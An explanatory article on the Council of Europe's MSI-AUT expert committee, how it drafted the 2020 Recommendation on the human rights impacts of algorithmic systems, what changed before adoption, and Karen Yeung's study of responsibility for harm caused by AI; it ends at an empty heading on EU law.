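# The Council of Europe's expert committee on algorithms and human rights (MSI-AUT), 2018–2019

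## What the committee was and how it worked

MSI-AUT was a committee of 13 experts that drafted texts on algorithms, artificial intelligence (AI) and human rights for the Council of Europe in 2018 and 2019. Its full title referred to the "human rights dimensions of automated data processing" and "different forms of artificial intelligence". The experts met four times in Strasbourg. Their main product was a draft recommendation to governments on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. The organisation's member states adopted it on 8 April 2020 as Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 ("the Recommendation").

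### The Council of Europe and its texts

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union and much larger, with 47 member states when the committee sat. All of them were parties to the European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention"). A person who believes that a state has violated the Convention can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. The Court's judgments are binding on the state.

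The governments decide through the Committee of Ministers, where their ambassadors in Strasbourg do most of the work. A treaty, such as the Convention, binds every state that ratifies it. The Committee of Ministers uses non-binding recommendations to tell governments what their law and practice should look like, and it can ask them to report on what they have done. A declaration is a public statement of position, usually shorter and without detailed guidelines. MSI-AUT wrote no treaty, so any legal force behind words such as "must" and "shall" in the Recommendation comes from the Convention and other law that already bound the states.

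The Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI) sat between the ministers and the experts. It consisted of government delegates responsible for freedom of expression, the media and internet governance, and it supervised MSI-AUT and reviewed its drafts. MSI-AUT's work on AI was therefore part of the organisation's media policy, and the people it recruited and one of the tasks it received reflected this.

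### What MSI-NET left behind

MSI-AUT took over from an earlier expert committee, MSI-NET, which worked in 2016 and 2017 on internet intermediaries, the companies that connect people online, host their content or help them search it. In 2018 the ministers adopted a recommendation MSI-NET had drafted on the duties of states and the responsibilities of these companies. MSI-NET also wrote a study, *Algorithms and Human Rights*, which the Council of Europe published in 2018 (DGI(2017)12). Benjamin Wagner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business was the rapporteur for the study, the member who writes the draft for the others to discuss.

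A later Council of Europe leaflet reduced the study to one conclusion, that the growing use of algorithmic systems can affect all human rights. That is a good reason to do more work, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to start. The study's account of how the harm comes about is more useful. Wagner and his colleagues wanted scrutiny of the whole decision-making process, not just the algorithm, because code has no effect on anyone's rights until people apply it to other people. An official or moderator who formally takes the decision may simply approve what the software has prepared, for lack of time, context or skill, so the line between automated and semi-automated decisions is blurred in practice.

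MSI-NET was unsure whether regulation was feasible at that stage. Still, its members agreed at their last meeting to end the study with a call for further work towards new standards, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2017). MSI-AUT's first task was more or less the work they had called for.

Several people carried over as well. Wolfgang Schulz, a law professor in Hamburg, chaired MSI-NET and became vice-chair of MSI-AUT. Tanja Kerševan Smokvina of Slovenia sat on both committees, and Charlotte Altenhöner-Dion was secretary to both. Gabrielle Guillemin and Joe McNamee had represented campaign groups at MSI-NET's last meeting and were full members of MSI-AUT. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official and former MSI-NET member, chaired the CDMSI while it reviewed MSI-AUT's drafts.

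### Mandate, money and members

The terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Human Rights Dimensions of Automated Data Processing*, ran from January 2018 to December 2019 and contained three tasks:

- follow up the MSI-NET study, with a view to a "possible standard setting instrument";
- study how new digital technologies, including AI, may affect people's rights;
- study liability and jurisdiction in civil and administrative defamation law.

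The first item did not require the committee to draft a recommendation, but the agenda for its first meeting, attached to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2018), already listed one among the texts it was expected to produce.

The committee had a modest budget of €34,100 a year for two meetings of two days each, to cover travel, daily allowances, interpretation, translation and printing. Its secretariat consisted of half a senior post and half a support post. The committee had four texts to produce and eight days of meetings in two years, so it had to do most of the writing between meetings.

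The CDMSI designated seven members to represent member states, and the Secretary General of the Council of Europe appointed six independent experts. These experts needed recognised expertise in freedom of expression and media independence, but the criteria did not mention computing. The committee as a whole covered a wider range of fields. Five members were lawyers. Schulz, Natali Helberger (Amsterdam), Pierluigi Perri (Milan) and Karen Yeung (Birmingham) held university posts, Yeung's in both law and computer science, and Guillemin worked for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Abraham Bernstein (Zurich) and Seda Gürses (Leuven) worked in computer science and Luciano Floridi (Oxford) in philosophy. Jorge Cancio and Evgenios Nastos were civil servants from Switzerland and Greece. Luukas Ilves, an Estonian, came from a think tank, McNamee ran the campaign network European Digital Rights,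 and Kerševan Smokvina was a media governance consultant who also lectured at an engineering faculty.

The term "state representative" was used loosely. The attendance lists give a country for seven people, presumably the CDMSI's designees, but only two of them, Cancio and Nastos, worked for a government when the committee first met. McNamee, who held the Irish seat, was among the five who did not.

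Other member states could send people at their own expense. EU bodies, observer states such as Mexico and the United States, UN agencies, companies, academics and campaign groups could also attend but not vote.

### Drafting the Recommendation

At the first meeting, on 6 and 7 March 2018, the members elected Ilves as chair and Schulz as vice-chair, both unopposed. They agreed to follow up the MSI-NET study with two texts: a short document on the power of algorithms to manipulate opinion, which became a declaration, and a draft recommendation on algorithms and human rights. Perri became rapporteur for the recommendation, and Yeung for a study of responsibility and AI.

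The members also decided not to define AI. The Council of Europe's meeting report records this decision under Yeung's study, where they preferred to discuss the main properties of AI, such as autonomy and learning. The Recommendation avoids having to define AI by using the term "algorithmic systems", which also covers software that does not learn.

The road map from that meeting scheduled a first draft for September 2018, a revised draft for March 2019, consultations over the summer, a final text in September and CDMSI approval at the end of the year. The committee kept to this schedule even though its rapporteur, Perri, unexpectedly became unavailable within six months. Julia Powles, an outside consultant and research fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute and Cornell Tech, wrote the first draft.

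The members discussed her draft at the second meeting, probably held on 17–18 September. (The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2018) gives those dates in the list of participants but 18–19 September in the heading. The CDMSI's steering group, or Bureau, also used the earlier dates in the Council of Europe's *Report of the 14th meeting* (2018).) The members wanted an "innovation-neutral" approach and a clearer distinction between what states owe under human rights law and what companies should do as part of their corporate responsibility. They asked for new chapters on data analysis and modelling, and decided not to cover particular sectors in detail.

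In October the Bureau pressed for a shorter text that covered benefits as well as risks. The secretariat replied that the committee's job was to look at the risks, since the existing debate had neglected them. By 12 November the restructuring was done. The Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018) has one part on states and one on private actors, with the same seven chapter headings in each. Parts of it were bold for an intergovernmental body. For example, the drafters included a "right to obfuscation", which would let people deliberately feed confusing or misleading information to systems that collect data on them.

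Perri was back for the third meeting, in March 2019, now as co-rapporteur with McNamee. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2019) for that session, the members asked them to make clear that the text covered other automated processes as well as machine learning. They also wanted the chapter on states to separate how governments should handle the systems they build or buy from what laws they should pass to control everyone else's. In June the CDMSI welcomed the new structure, asked for subtitles to make the guidelines easier to read, and agreed to a public consultation.

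At the same session, the CDMSI sent the committee's two studies to the ministers, according to the Council of Europe's June *Meeting report* (2019). The study on defamation examined "libel tourism", the practice of suing in whichever country's courts suit the claimant best, and the risk this poses to free expression online. It had little to do with algorithms. The committee had an outside consultant, Emeric Prevost, write the study, and its comments mostly called for caution. Members found the term "libel tourism" loaded and wanted Prevost to acknowledge that a choice of court can be legitimate. They also asked for more examples from civil law countries, and wanted good practices worded softly so that nobody would mistake the study for a proposal for new standards.

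The consultation on the draft recommendation ran from 5 July to 19 August 2019, as announced in the Council of Europe's *Invitation to comment by 19 August 2019* (2019). It drew more than 50 sets of comments, compared with 23 for MSI-NET's draft on intermediaries two years earlier. Commenters included two departments of the European Commission and the committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. *Algorithmic accountability* (2019), published by the digital rights group Access Now, summarises the group's joint submission with the Wikimedia Foundation. Among other things, they wanted the text to mention freedom of assembly explicitly. The experts' final text lists it among the rights at stake, though the published record does not link changes to particular comments.

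The committee met for the last time on 23 and 24 September. The co-rapporteurs explained how they had dealt with comments that partly contradicted each other, and the members then went through the text line by line. The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2019) for this meeting records that the members reached consensus on the second day. They had until 29 September to object in writing to the most disputed paragraphs, and nobody did.

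### Who was in the room

At that last meeting the members stressed how much interdisciplinary discussion, face to face, had mattered. The attendance lists allow a rough check.

| Meeting | Members present (of 13) | Lawyers (of 5) | Computer scientists (of 2) | Member states sending extra representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 March 2018 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 17–18 September 2018 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
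| 18–19 March 2019 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 23–24 September 2019 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Members filled 38 of a possible 52 places at the committee's meetings. Bernstein, Cancio, Ilves, McNamee, Schulz and Yeung attended every meeting. The committee's one philosopher, Floridi, attended only the first, so he missed every meeting at which members had a draft to discuss. Computer science was better represented, by Bernstein at every meeting and Gürses at both September meetings. But neither was a rapporteur, and the people who wrote the successive drafts of the Recommendation came from law and digital rights campaigning. On this evidence, the committee's work was mostly a legal and policy exercise, with a computer scientist available to consult.

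Five of the 13 members were women. Yeung was the only one of them at the March 2019 meeting, and Kerševan Smokvina, the committee's gender equality rapporteur, missed both meetings that year.

Among the non-voting participants, the European Commission and the European Broadcasting Union attended all four meetings, and Google and Microsoft each attended three. ARTICLE 19 sent a colleague to the second and third meetings in Guillemin's absence, and Amnesty International attended the last. Governments generally showed less interest. Moldova and Turkey sent officials to every meeting, while France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent none, although they could still give their views through the CDMSI.

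The attendance lists are only a rough guide to who contributed. They don't show who spoke, and members could also comment in writing between meetings. The minutes record what the committee agreed but rarely who argued for it. The lists may also be incomplete. The data protection committee wrote that its expert, Alessandro Mantelero of Turin, attended every meeting, but his name is missing from the first list.

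### After the experts had finished

Access Now dated the finished text to 4 November 2019, about six weeks after the experts reached consensus. The next day the CDMSI sent it to its delegations and asked for comments by 24 November, according to the data protection committee's response, the Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Draft Recommendation on the Human Rights Impact* (2019). The government delegates could still change any part of the text. The Council of Europe's *Draft Annotated Agenda* (2019) for their December meeting set aside an hour and forty minutes for MSI-AUT's report and draft together. The delegates approved the draft "with some minor adjustments", according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 17th meeting* (2019), and sent it on for legal and linguistic checks. The Committee of Ministers adopted it four months later.

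Most of the differences between the experts' version and the adopted one can fairly be called "minor", such as replacing "meaningful" with "effective" or "full" in several places. At least one is more substantial. In paragraph 10 of their final text, the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, the experts wrote that many uses of algorithmic systems have minimal potential to harm an individual's rights and so trigger no state obligations or company responsibilities. Those duties would begin only with a "significant human rights impact" on individuals or whole groups. Under paragraph 10 of the adopted text, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020), the potential for any adverse impact is enough. The adopted text also drops the word "significant" from the passage on which impacts governments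 should monitor.

The published records do not show who made this change, or at what stage. It may have come from the data protection committee's opinion of 21 November. Its members had objected to a passage that limited a company's duty to inform people and let them refuse consent to systems with potential for significant impact. They were concerned that a reader could conclude companies had no such duty for systems below that level.

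## What the Recommendation asks of states and companies

The text that the Council of Europe adopted in April 2020 opens with nine requests to governments. An appendix of guidelines follows, in three parts: Part A on scope, Part B on the obligations of states, and Part C on the responsibilities of companies. ("B.5.2" below means chapter 5, paragraph 2 of Part B.) The ministers ask governments to:

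1. check their laws, policies and own practices against the guidelines;
2. translate the text and circulate it widely;
3. use legislation and supervision to make companies obey the law and respect human rights;
4. give regulators the resources and authority to investigate;
5. consult everyone concerned, with particular attention to vulnerable groups;
6. build expertise in public and private institutions;
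7. help people understand automated decisions and protect themselves;
8. take account of the energy and natural resources that large digital services use;
9. review progress regularly and report on it, at home and within the Committee of Ministers.

Reporting is the only check on the governments themselves, and it comes with no deadline or penalty.

Parts B and C share six chapters: general principles; data management; analysis and modelling; transparency, accountability and remedies; precautionary measures; and research, innovation and public awareness. Part B has 30 paragraphs and Part C has 20.

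### Which systems count, and which are high-risk

A.2 defines an algorithmic system as an application that performs tasks "such as" gathering, sorting, classifying or inferring data, or that selects, prioritises, recommends or decides. The examples in A.8 range from spam filters to border control and recruitment. The definition covers software that only advises an official. It also covers software that uses no personal data (A.6), because such software can still affect people's rights.

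Read literally, the definition would also cover a spreadsheet that sorts names. The next sentence of A.2 describes systems that allow "adaptive services at scale and in real time", but it is unclear whether that is a condition or just a description. The definition excludes rules that officials apply by hand, however mechanical those rules are. The list of tasks does not mention generating text or images, but the definition could still cover it because "such as" introduces the list.

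With a definition this wide, a lot depends on the thresholds:

- Any potential adverse impact on human rights engages the obligations of states and the responsibilities of companies (A.10).
- A potentially "significant" impact calls for an impact assessment (B.5.1) and for notice to the people affected (B.4.2).
- "High risk" makes the assessment mandatory (B.5.1), and adds independent expert review (B.5.3) and stricter standards of explanation (B.4.1).

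The ministers defined "high risk" but not "significant". The experts had defined a "significant human rights impact" in their version of paragraph 10, but the whole passage was cut. The word still appears in at least seven clauses, so each government or company has to decide what it means.

A use is high-risk under A.11 if it can have serious consequences for individuals, or if a lack of alternatives makes infringement of their rights particularly likely. Examples include public services that people cannot opt out of, decisions with legal weight, and risk assessment in the courts. Decisions by private bodies count too, so a bank or an employer could be covered.

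The test for high risk in A.11 does not use a list of sectors or products, which makes it hard to evade by relabelling a product. But A.11 does not specify who applies the test, so whoever wants to use a system will usually be the first to judge its risk. The test also fits some harms badly. For example, a system that slightly influences millions of voters may have no serious consequences for any one of them, although C.5.1 mentions micro-targeting as a source of high risk.

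The Council of Europe's data protection committee objected to the reasoning about opting out. The committee wrote that people who have no choice are harder to protect, but that the impact on them is not necessarily higher. That seems right for software that plans refuse collection, for example. The ministers left the passage unchanged, and a Council of Europe leaflet goes further, treating the impacts of public bodies' algorithmic decisions as high-risk in general.

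### An invented example: scoring claimants for fraud

Suppose, with invented figures, that a city pays benefits to 50,000 people, 500 of whom are cheating, and wants to buy software that scores claimants for fraud. The software catches 400 of the cheats but also flags 2% of the honest claimants, which is 990 people. So about seven in ten of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A.5 contains the general warning that statistical systems always make errors and that the number of people who suffer from those errors grows with scale. This use of software is clearly high-risk, since losing benefits is serious and claimants can't opt out without giving up the money.

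Before it signs a contract, the city should consult claimants (B.1.2) and carry out a human rights impact assessment, a documented examination of how the system may affect people's rights (B.5.2). It should check whether harmless-looking information, such as a postcode, stands in for ethnic origin (B.2.2), and test the software against alternatives, perhaps random checks (B.3.6). The supplier has to take part in the assessment, because B.5.2 extends to companies that work for the state, and the supplier should not use trade secrets to hold it up. The city should then repeat the assessment during development, at regular milestones and for as long as it uses the system.

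Independent experts review the assessment (B.5.3), and the city publishes it. The supplier should submit the system to regular expert review (C.5.1). When the supplier publishes its own assessment results, it can put confidential details in a separate appendix for the supervisory authorities (C.5.3). Claimants should take part in design, testing and review with "real decision-making power", but only "where appropriate", a qualifier that a reluctant city could easily use to avoid involving them.

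Suppose the reviewers find that most of the people the software wrongly flags are recent immigrants, because the supplier trained it on past investigations that singled them out. The supplier should adjust the system or stop developing it (C.3.2). If nothing reduces the risk, the city should not use the software (B.5.4). If the software is already running, the city should switch it off at least until there is an adequate fix.

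Suppose instead the supplier solves the problem and the city goes ahead. The city should make clear to claimants, at their first contact, that software helps assess their claims (B.4.2). This applies even if an official makes the final decision, because the clause covers decisions "taken or aided by" algorithmic systems. The supplier should meet the same standard (C.1.3) and provide enough information about the system for people to challenge it (C.4.1).

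A claimant whom the software wrongly flags can then contest the result (B.4.3). The city should give her an explanation, a hearing, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision, and it cannot ask her to waive this right. The supplier should keep human reviewers accessible (C.4.2). The weak point is the meaning of "non-automated". Under the first draft, of November 2018, she could have had the decision remade and justified by reasoning that did not rely on algorithmic systems. Under the adopted wording, an official who looks at the same score and confirms it could plausibly claim to have made a non-automated decision. The ministers also left open whether the city should keep paying her while she contests the result, which may matter most to her.

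If the city still gets it wrong, the state should give her access to an impartial procedure, and to a court if that procedure is not enough or she prefers a court (B.4.5). The clause refers to the Convention's articles on fair trial, effective remedies and discrimination. The supplier should have its own complaints system, including collective redress (C.4.4). The city should remedy any violation immediately (B.5.4) and use what it learns to correct the software (B.4.4). The 2018 draft mentioned apology, rectification and compensation, but the adopted text does not specify the form of the remedy. The Recommendation is not binding, so she would have to rely on national law or the Convention to sue.

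### Where companies have more room

The city should give up a system if it cannot mitigate a serious risk. The guidelines are less strict for a private insurer that runs the same software on its own customers. Under C.5.4, the insurer should resolve failures as quickly as possible and suspend the activities concerned "where appropriate". Under C.5.1, it should be able to ask the supervisory authorities for advice.

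States also have a broader instruction in A.15 to take a precautionary approach and require the refusal of systems that carry high risks of irreversible damage or are too opaque for people to control. The Council of Europe's *Algorithms and automation* (2020), which announced the Recommendation, opened with this approach.

C.1.3 narrows the gap a little by applying six paragraphs of Part B to companies as well. Under one of these, B.3.3, anyone who finds a significant restriction of rights during testing should fix it immediately or suspend the system until they can. But C.1.3 leaves out B.4.3 and B.5.4. The insurer's customers should be able to reach a human reviewer, but they have no claim to a non-automated decision, and no rule bars the insurer from using a system whose risks it cannot mitigate.

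The split between the two parts follows the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which cover the state's duty to protect human rights, the corporate responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy. States have obligations under the human rights treaties they have signed. Companies have not signed these treaties, so the Guiding Principles give them a "responsibility", a standard of conduct expected of them whether or not the state meets its own obligations. Companies meet this responsibility mainly through due diligence. According to *The UN Guiding Principles*, an introduction to the document, they must know their actual or potential impacts, prevent and mitigate abuses, and be able to show that they respect human rights. The ministers wrote that companies "must" exercise due diligence (C.1.1), although most of Part C uses "should". Neither the Recommendation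 nor the Guiding Principles are binding, so the stronger verb adds no legal force.

This explains the different vocabulary, but it doesn't really justify "where appropriate". According to Global NAPs, a website on national plans for business and human rights, respecting rights includes the idea of "do no harm". A company that keeps running a system after finding a serious harm it cannot reduce hardly meets that standard. A better, practical defence is that the ministers were addressing governments and could leave them to write hard limits into law. Until a government does so, the company decides whether to stop running the system.

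### What changed between the experts' draft and adoption

Paragraph 10 and other clauses changed after the experts had finished. The table compares their final draft with the adopted text, leaving out paragraph 10 and stylistic changes.

| Clause | Experts' final draft | Adopted text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.15 | Risk management processes should require the refusal of certain systems | Member states should require it | Firmer |
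| B.2.1 | People control their data, and not only personal data | People control their data, "including through interoperability" | Mixed |
| B.3.6 | Compare alternatives to test the system and the decision to use or buy it | Compare alternatives to test the system | Softer |
| B.4.1 | No mention of labels | Transparency includes ethics labels or seals | Addition |
| B.4.2 | Algorithmic decisions should be identifiable | They should be identifiable and traceable | Firmer |
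| B.5.2 | Do not buy a system if trade secrets frustrate a meaningful assessment | Trade secrets should not inhibit an effective assessment | Softer |
| B.5.3 | Create tiered processes for independent oversight | Identify or create them "where necessary" | Softer |
| B.5.4 | No public use if nobody can "meaningfully" mitigate significant risks | The same, without "meaningfully" | Arguably softer |
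| C.2.1 | Companies offer a choice about consent if their system may have significant impacts | They offer it for all their systems | Firmer |
| C.3.3 | Prevent illegal access by third parties | Prevent it by third parties and the company's own staff | Firmer |

The change to B.5.2 is probably the most important of these. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, had listed the trade-secrets rule among the notable points in the draft. The rule let a public buyer tell a supplier who refused to disclose how a system worked that there would be no contract without an assessment. The adopted clause has the same aim but sets no consequence for refusing. A careful city could still refuse the contract, since it should assess the system before buying it and cannot do so without the information, but a city in a hurry could settle for a partial assessment and call it effective.

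Nearly any risk can be reduced a little, so a supplier could argue that a token improvement counts as mitigation under B.5.4. Including the word "meaningfully" would have made that argument harder.

The adopted text partly restored one provision that had been weakened during drafting. The first draft included a "right to obfuscation", but the final draft recognised only that people may make themselves "illegible" to machines. The adopted B.2.1 mentions obfuscation by name again, as a valid way for people to control information about themselves, though no longer as a separate right.

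### What the commenters asked for

Access Now's *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver* (2019) lists what the organisation and the Wikimedia Foundation requested during the public consultation. They wanted impact assessments to be mandatory for systems that public authorities use, with external review by an independent oversight body. The final text meets most of this request. It says states should assess all the systems they buy (B.5.2), but it uses the word "mandatory" and calls for independent review only for high-risk ones. B.6.2 reflects their request that research take account of marginalised groups, and C.1.4 reflects their request that companies follow a standard due diligence framework to avoid discrimination.

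Access Now and Wikimedia also thought it essential to separate impact assessments, as an obligation of states, from due diligence by companies. The final text did not adopt this separation. Under the guidelines, companies should carry out both due diligence (C.1.1) and impact assessments (C.5.3), but the guidelines do not explain how the two relate.

The Council of Europe's data protection committee commented on the finished draft, so its requests are easier to compare with the later changes, though the records don't prove a connection. It suggested consulting particular sectors separately, and B.1.1 now provides for this "where appropriate". It warned about using data out of context, and B.2.2 now covers "decontextualised use". The changes to C.2.1 and C.3.3 in the table also match its comments, as does a new reference to data protection standards in the clause on privacy settings (C.2.2).

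The committee's more far-reaching objections had no visible effect. It pointed out that B.5.1 makes assessment mandatory only for high-risk systems. This is narrower than the modernised Convention 108, under which anyone who processes personal data should first examine the likely impact, whatever the level of risk. B.5.1 stayed the same. This gap matters less for systems that states buy, because B.5.2 has no risk threshold, so it mainly concerns companies.

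The committee also noted that consent is only one of the legal grounds for processing personal data. The first draft allowed for "another legitimate basis laid down by law", but the final draft and the adopted text mention only consent. Removing the threshold from C.2.1 made this problem worse. Companies should now tell everyone affected by their systems that they can give or withdraw consent to all uses of their data. A bank cannot truthfully say this if the law requires it to screen payments for money laundering.

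Three smaller objections also failed to change the text:

- The law that permits a system should already have settled whether its goal is legitimate, so testers need not evaluate this again (B.3.3).
- A system meant for one group does not need a diverse test population (B.3.5).
- Alternatives to an essential algorithmic service may perform worse, for example when a hospital uses AI to read images (B.5.2).

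The last of these is the least convincing because B.5.2 only asks states to keep alternatives viable, which a hospital could do without using them routinely.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which attended MSI-AUT's meetings as an observer, was the most satisfied of the three. ECNL (2020) reported that most of its suggestions were adopted, including passages on regular testing and auditing (B.3.3), transparency in public procurement (B.4.1) and consultation by companies (C.4.5). It had also wanted explicit references to civil society and human rights organisations in the clauses on making laws (B.1.1) and on impact assessments (B.5.2). B.1.1 refers only to "all relevant stakeholders", but request 5 includes civil society among them, so the omission matters little. B.5.2 hints at such groups only with the word "consultatively". Under B.1.2, the invented city should still consult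 the claimants themselves, but it could leave out the welfare and human rights groups that might speak for them.

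## The study on responsibility and the declaration on manipulation

The Recommendation leaves open who should pay or take the blame when an algorithmic system harms someone. Yeung (2019), the committee's rapporteur, took up that question in *Responsibility and AI*. She covered only AI that existed or was plausible within five years, and assumed that progress would continue in task-specific systems and not lead to general AI. She left out military uses and indirect effects such as mass unemployment.

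The committee had decided not to define AI, but Yeung needed a working definition, so she borrowed the European Commission's, which describes AI as systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. The five years her study looked ahead ended in 2024, when general-purpose chatbots were already in wide use. Her examples have dated more than her argument, which is mostly about what people who build and use machines owe to those they hurt.

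She drew mainly on philosophy and legal scholarship, not on the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Her models of liability come from Anglo-American law, the tradition she trained in, although most Council of Europe states have civil law systems. She offered them only to illustrate the choices available.

### Two distinctions

Backward-looking responsibility concerns who answers for harm that has already happened, and forward-looking responsibility concerns people's duties to prevent it. Yeung thinks a society needs both, and partly for this reason she objects to the ethics codes that technology companies were publishing at the time. The codes listed duties for designers and developers but tended to avoid the question of compensation, so an injured person could have no one to seek compensation from even if the developer had carried out every duty. Usually no outside body could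 punish a company for breaking its own code.

Yeung also separates violations of human rights from tangible harm to health, property or the environment. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Yeung treats this as a violation of freedom of expression that caused no substantial tangible harm. A self-driving car that injures a wild animal causes tangible harm without violating anyone's rights, while one that kills a pedestrian causes tangible harm and also violates the pedestrian's rights.

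### One wrongful arrest under four models

Suppose a police force uses face-recognition software that wrongly matches a woman's photograph to a robber's. Officers arrest her, break her wrist while handcuffing her and hold her overnight. The broken wrist is a tangible harm, and the arrest may also have violated her right to liberty. Yeung describes four models for deciding who is responsible for such harms and violations.

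Under a model based on intention or culpability, the core of criminal law, people answer only for what they freely chose to do while knowing the relevant facts. The software cannot meet that test, and neither can an officer who honestly believed the match or a developer who didn't know about this kind of error. An officer who knew the match was wrong and arrested her anyway would answer for the arrest and the injury, but otherwise probably nobody would.

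Under a risk or negligence model, people answer for harm they should have foreseen and did not take reasonable care to prevent. The police force would answer for the injury to the wrist if it carelessly let officers arrest people on the strength of a match alone, and the supplier would answer for it if it had not tested the software properly. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes the risk. Anyone could have foreseen that the software would sometimes confuse two people, though not that it would confuse this woman with that robber. Yeung makes the same point about the Uber car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018, after its software mistook her for another vehicle. She expects more errors to count as foreseeable as people get used to a technology, which would leave its earliest victims with the weakest claims.

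Under strict responsibility, the woman does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The state is responsible for the arrest if it violated her rights. The supplier is responsible for her wrist injury if a defect in the software caused it. However, software that worked as its developers intended may not count as defective unless "defective" means unfit for its purpose. The police force, as employer, is responsible for any unlawful act its officers committed on duty, even if the force itself did nothing wrong.

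Under mandatory insurance, an insurer or an industry-funded scheme would pay for her wrist, and nobody would have to work out whose fault it was. She would get her money even if the supplier had gone bankrupt. But the payment would not settle whether the arrest was lawful or make the police stop using the software.

Yeung does not recommend any one of these for tangible harm. Each strikes a different balance between people's freedom to act and everyone's interest in staying safe, and she regards the choice among them as political. She holds that responsibility for rights violations is strict, so she sees no such choice there.

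### Does machine autonomy leave a gap?

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. By his account, control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold changes its own rules, so its maker can no longer predict what it will do.

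In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did nothing wrong, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

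Yeung replies that this depends on one theory of moral responsibility, in which people deserve blame only for what they freely choose. The theory focuses on the person who acted and gives too little weight to the person who was harmed. The law considers both, which is why the woman could get compensation under three of the four models without proving that anyone chose the outcome. Yeung adds that the theory is particularly unsuited to rights violations. Where national law requires companies to respect freedom of expression, Facebook would be responsible for removing the photograph even if an algorithm had done it and no designer had foreseen it.

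This is a good answer to the question of who pays. Matthias partly invited it by treating moral and legal responsibility together, and he conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. It is a weaker answer to the question of who deserves blame, which the philosopher Danaher takes up in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. He accepts that strict liability, liability for the acts of others and insurance funds can cover compensation. But he cites experiments suggesting that people punish wrongdoers more because they deserve it than to deter or reform them. He argues that robots cannot deserve punishment, and that their makers do not either unless they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. As robots cause more harm, people will more often look for a culprit and find none. Yeung cites Danaher's paper but does not discuss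 this argument.

The two positions are compatible in the arrest case. The woman could receive compensation and win a judgment against the state, as Yeung would want, and still feel that nobody had been punished for what happened, as Danaher would predict. It is less clear how often this would happen, because there would be somebody to punish if a supplier had hidden a high error rate or a police chief had ignored earlier wrongful arrests, either of which could well be reckless.

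Philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps are real. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines them as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that fits strong intuitions. On that definition, a better theory might close the gap. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, also locate the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in the technology, which is close to Yeung's diagnosis. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places Matthias among the "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, and contrasts them with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. Yeung is closer to the deflationists, at least for cases with one system and an identifiable victim.

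### How strict is "strict"?

Much of Yeung's reply depends on her claim that responsibility for rights violations is strict. She describes this as widely understood, and her source when she argues for it is the UN Guiding Principles. They are an odd choice, because the due diligence they set out for companies is a standard of care, not strict responsibility.

The woman could rely on the Convention against her country but not against the software supplier. In a case against the state, she would not have to show that any officer was careless or meant to violate her rights. But whether there was a violation can depend on whether officials acted reasonably. Article 5 allows the police to arrest someone on reasonable suspicion of an offence, so arresting an innocent person does not automatically violate it. A court would have to decide whether a match from this software was enough for reasonable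 suspicion.

When a company causes the harm, the state's duty is often one of diligence. If security guards at a private shopping centre had detained the woman after a false match, the state would be responsible only if it had failed to take reasonable measures to protect her. Yeung herself describes this duty in a footnote, and it is much closer to negligence than to strict responsibility. Her claim is roughly right for the state's own actions. It is misleading for companies, which she says hold most of the power to deploy these systems, because their responsibility is only as strict as national law makes it.

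### When several people or systems are involved

The arrest case is simpler than most real ones. One company may have designed the software, another labelled the photographs that trained it, and a third supplied the cameras. A later update could have changed how the system behaved. Yeung calls this the problem of "many hands" and thinks it is a bigger problem for philosophers than for courts. Legal systems already have rules for cases with several defendants, and a victim may be able to get compensation before the defendants have settled how much each of them owes.

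She worries more about the people who supervise automated systems. Operators who override the software take the blame if that turns out badly, so it's safer for them to leave it alone. If the software then fails, people tend to blame the operators anyway. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Yeung's examples is a Tesla that collided with a truck in May 2016 because its autopilot had not detected the truck. Investigators found no defect in the autopilot and concluded that the driver had relied on it too much. Under Tesla's terms of service, he was expected to take over within four seconds if he noticed a problem. In the arrest case, the crumple zone could be an officer who had a few seconds to confirm the match. This is a good reason to doubt that a human reviewer is enough to make a system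 accountable, and the same doubt applies to the human review in the Recommendation.

Yeung has no comparable answer for systems that interact with each other. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the stock market plunged for five minutes and then corrected itself, for no apparent reason. Testing each algorithm separately doesn't show developers how it will behave among the others. Her appendix suggests precaution, and possibly bans, where interacting systems could cause a catastrophe that no single provider could reasonably have foreseen. This partly concedes Matthias's point, because if no provider could have foreseen the harm, a negligence claim fails, and strict liability still requires somebody to identify who caused it.

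### What EU law has settled since

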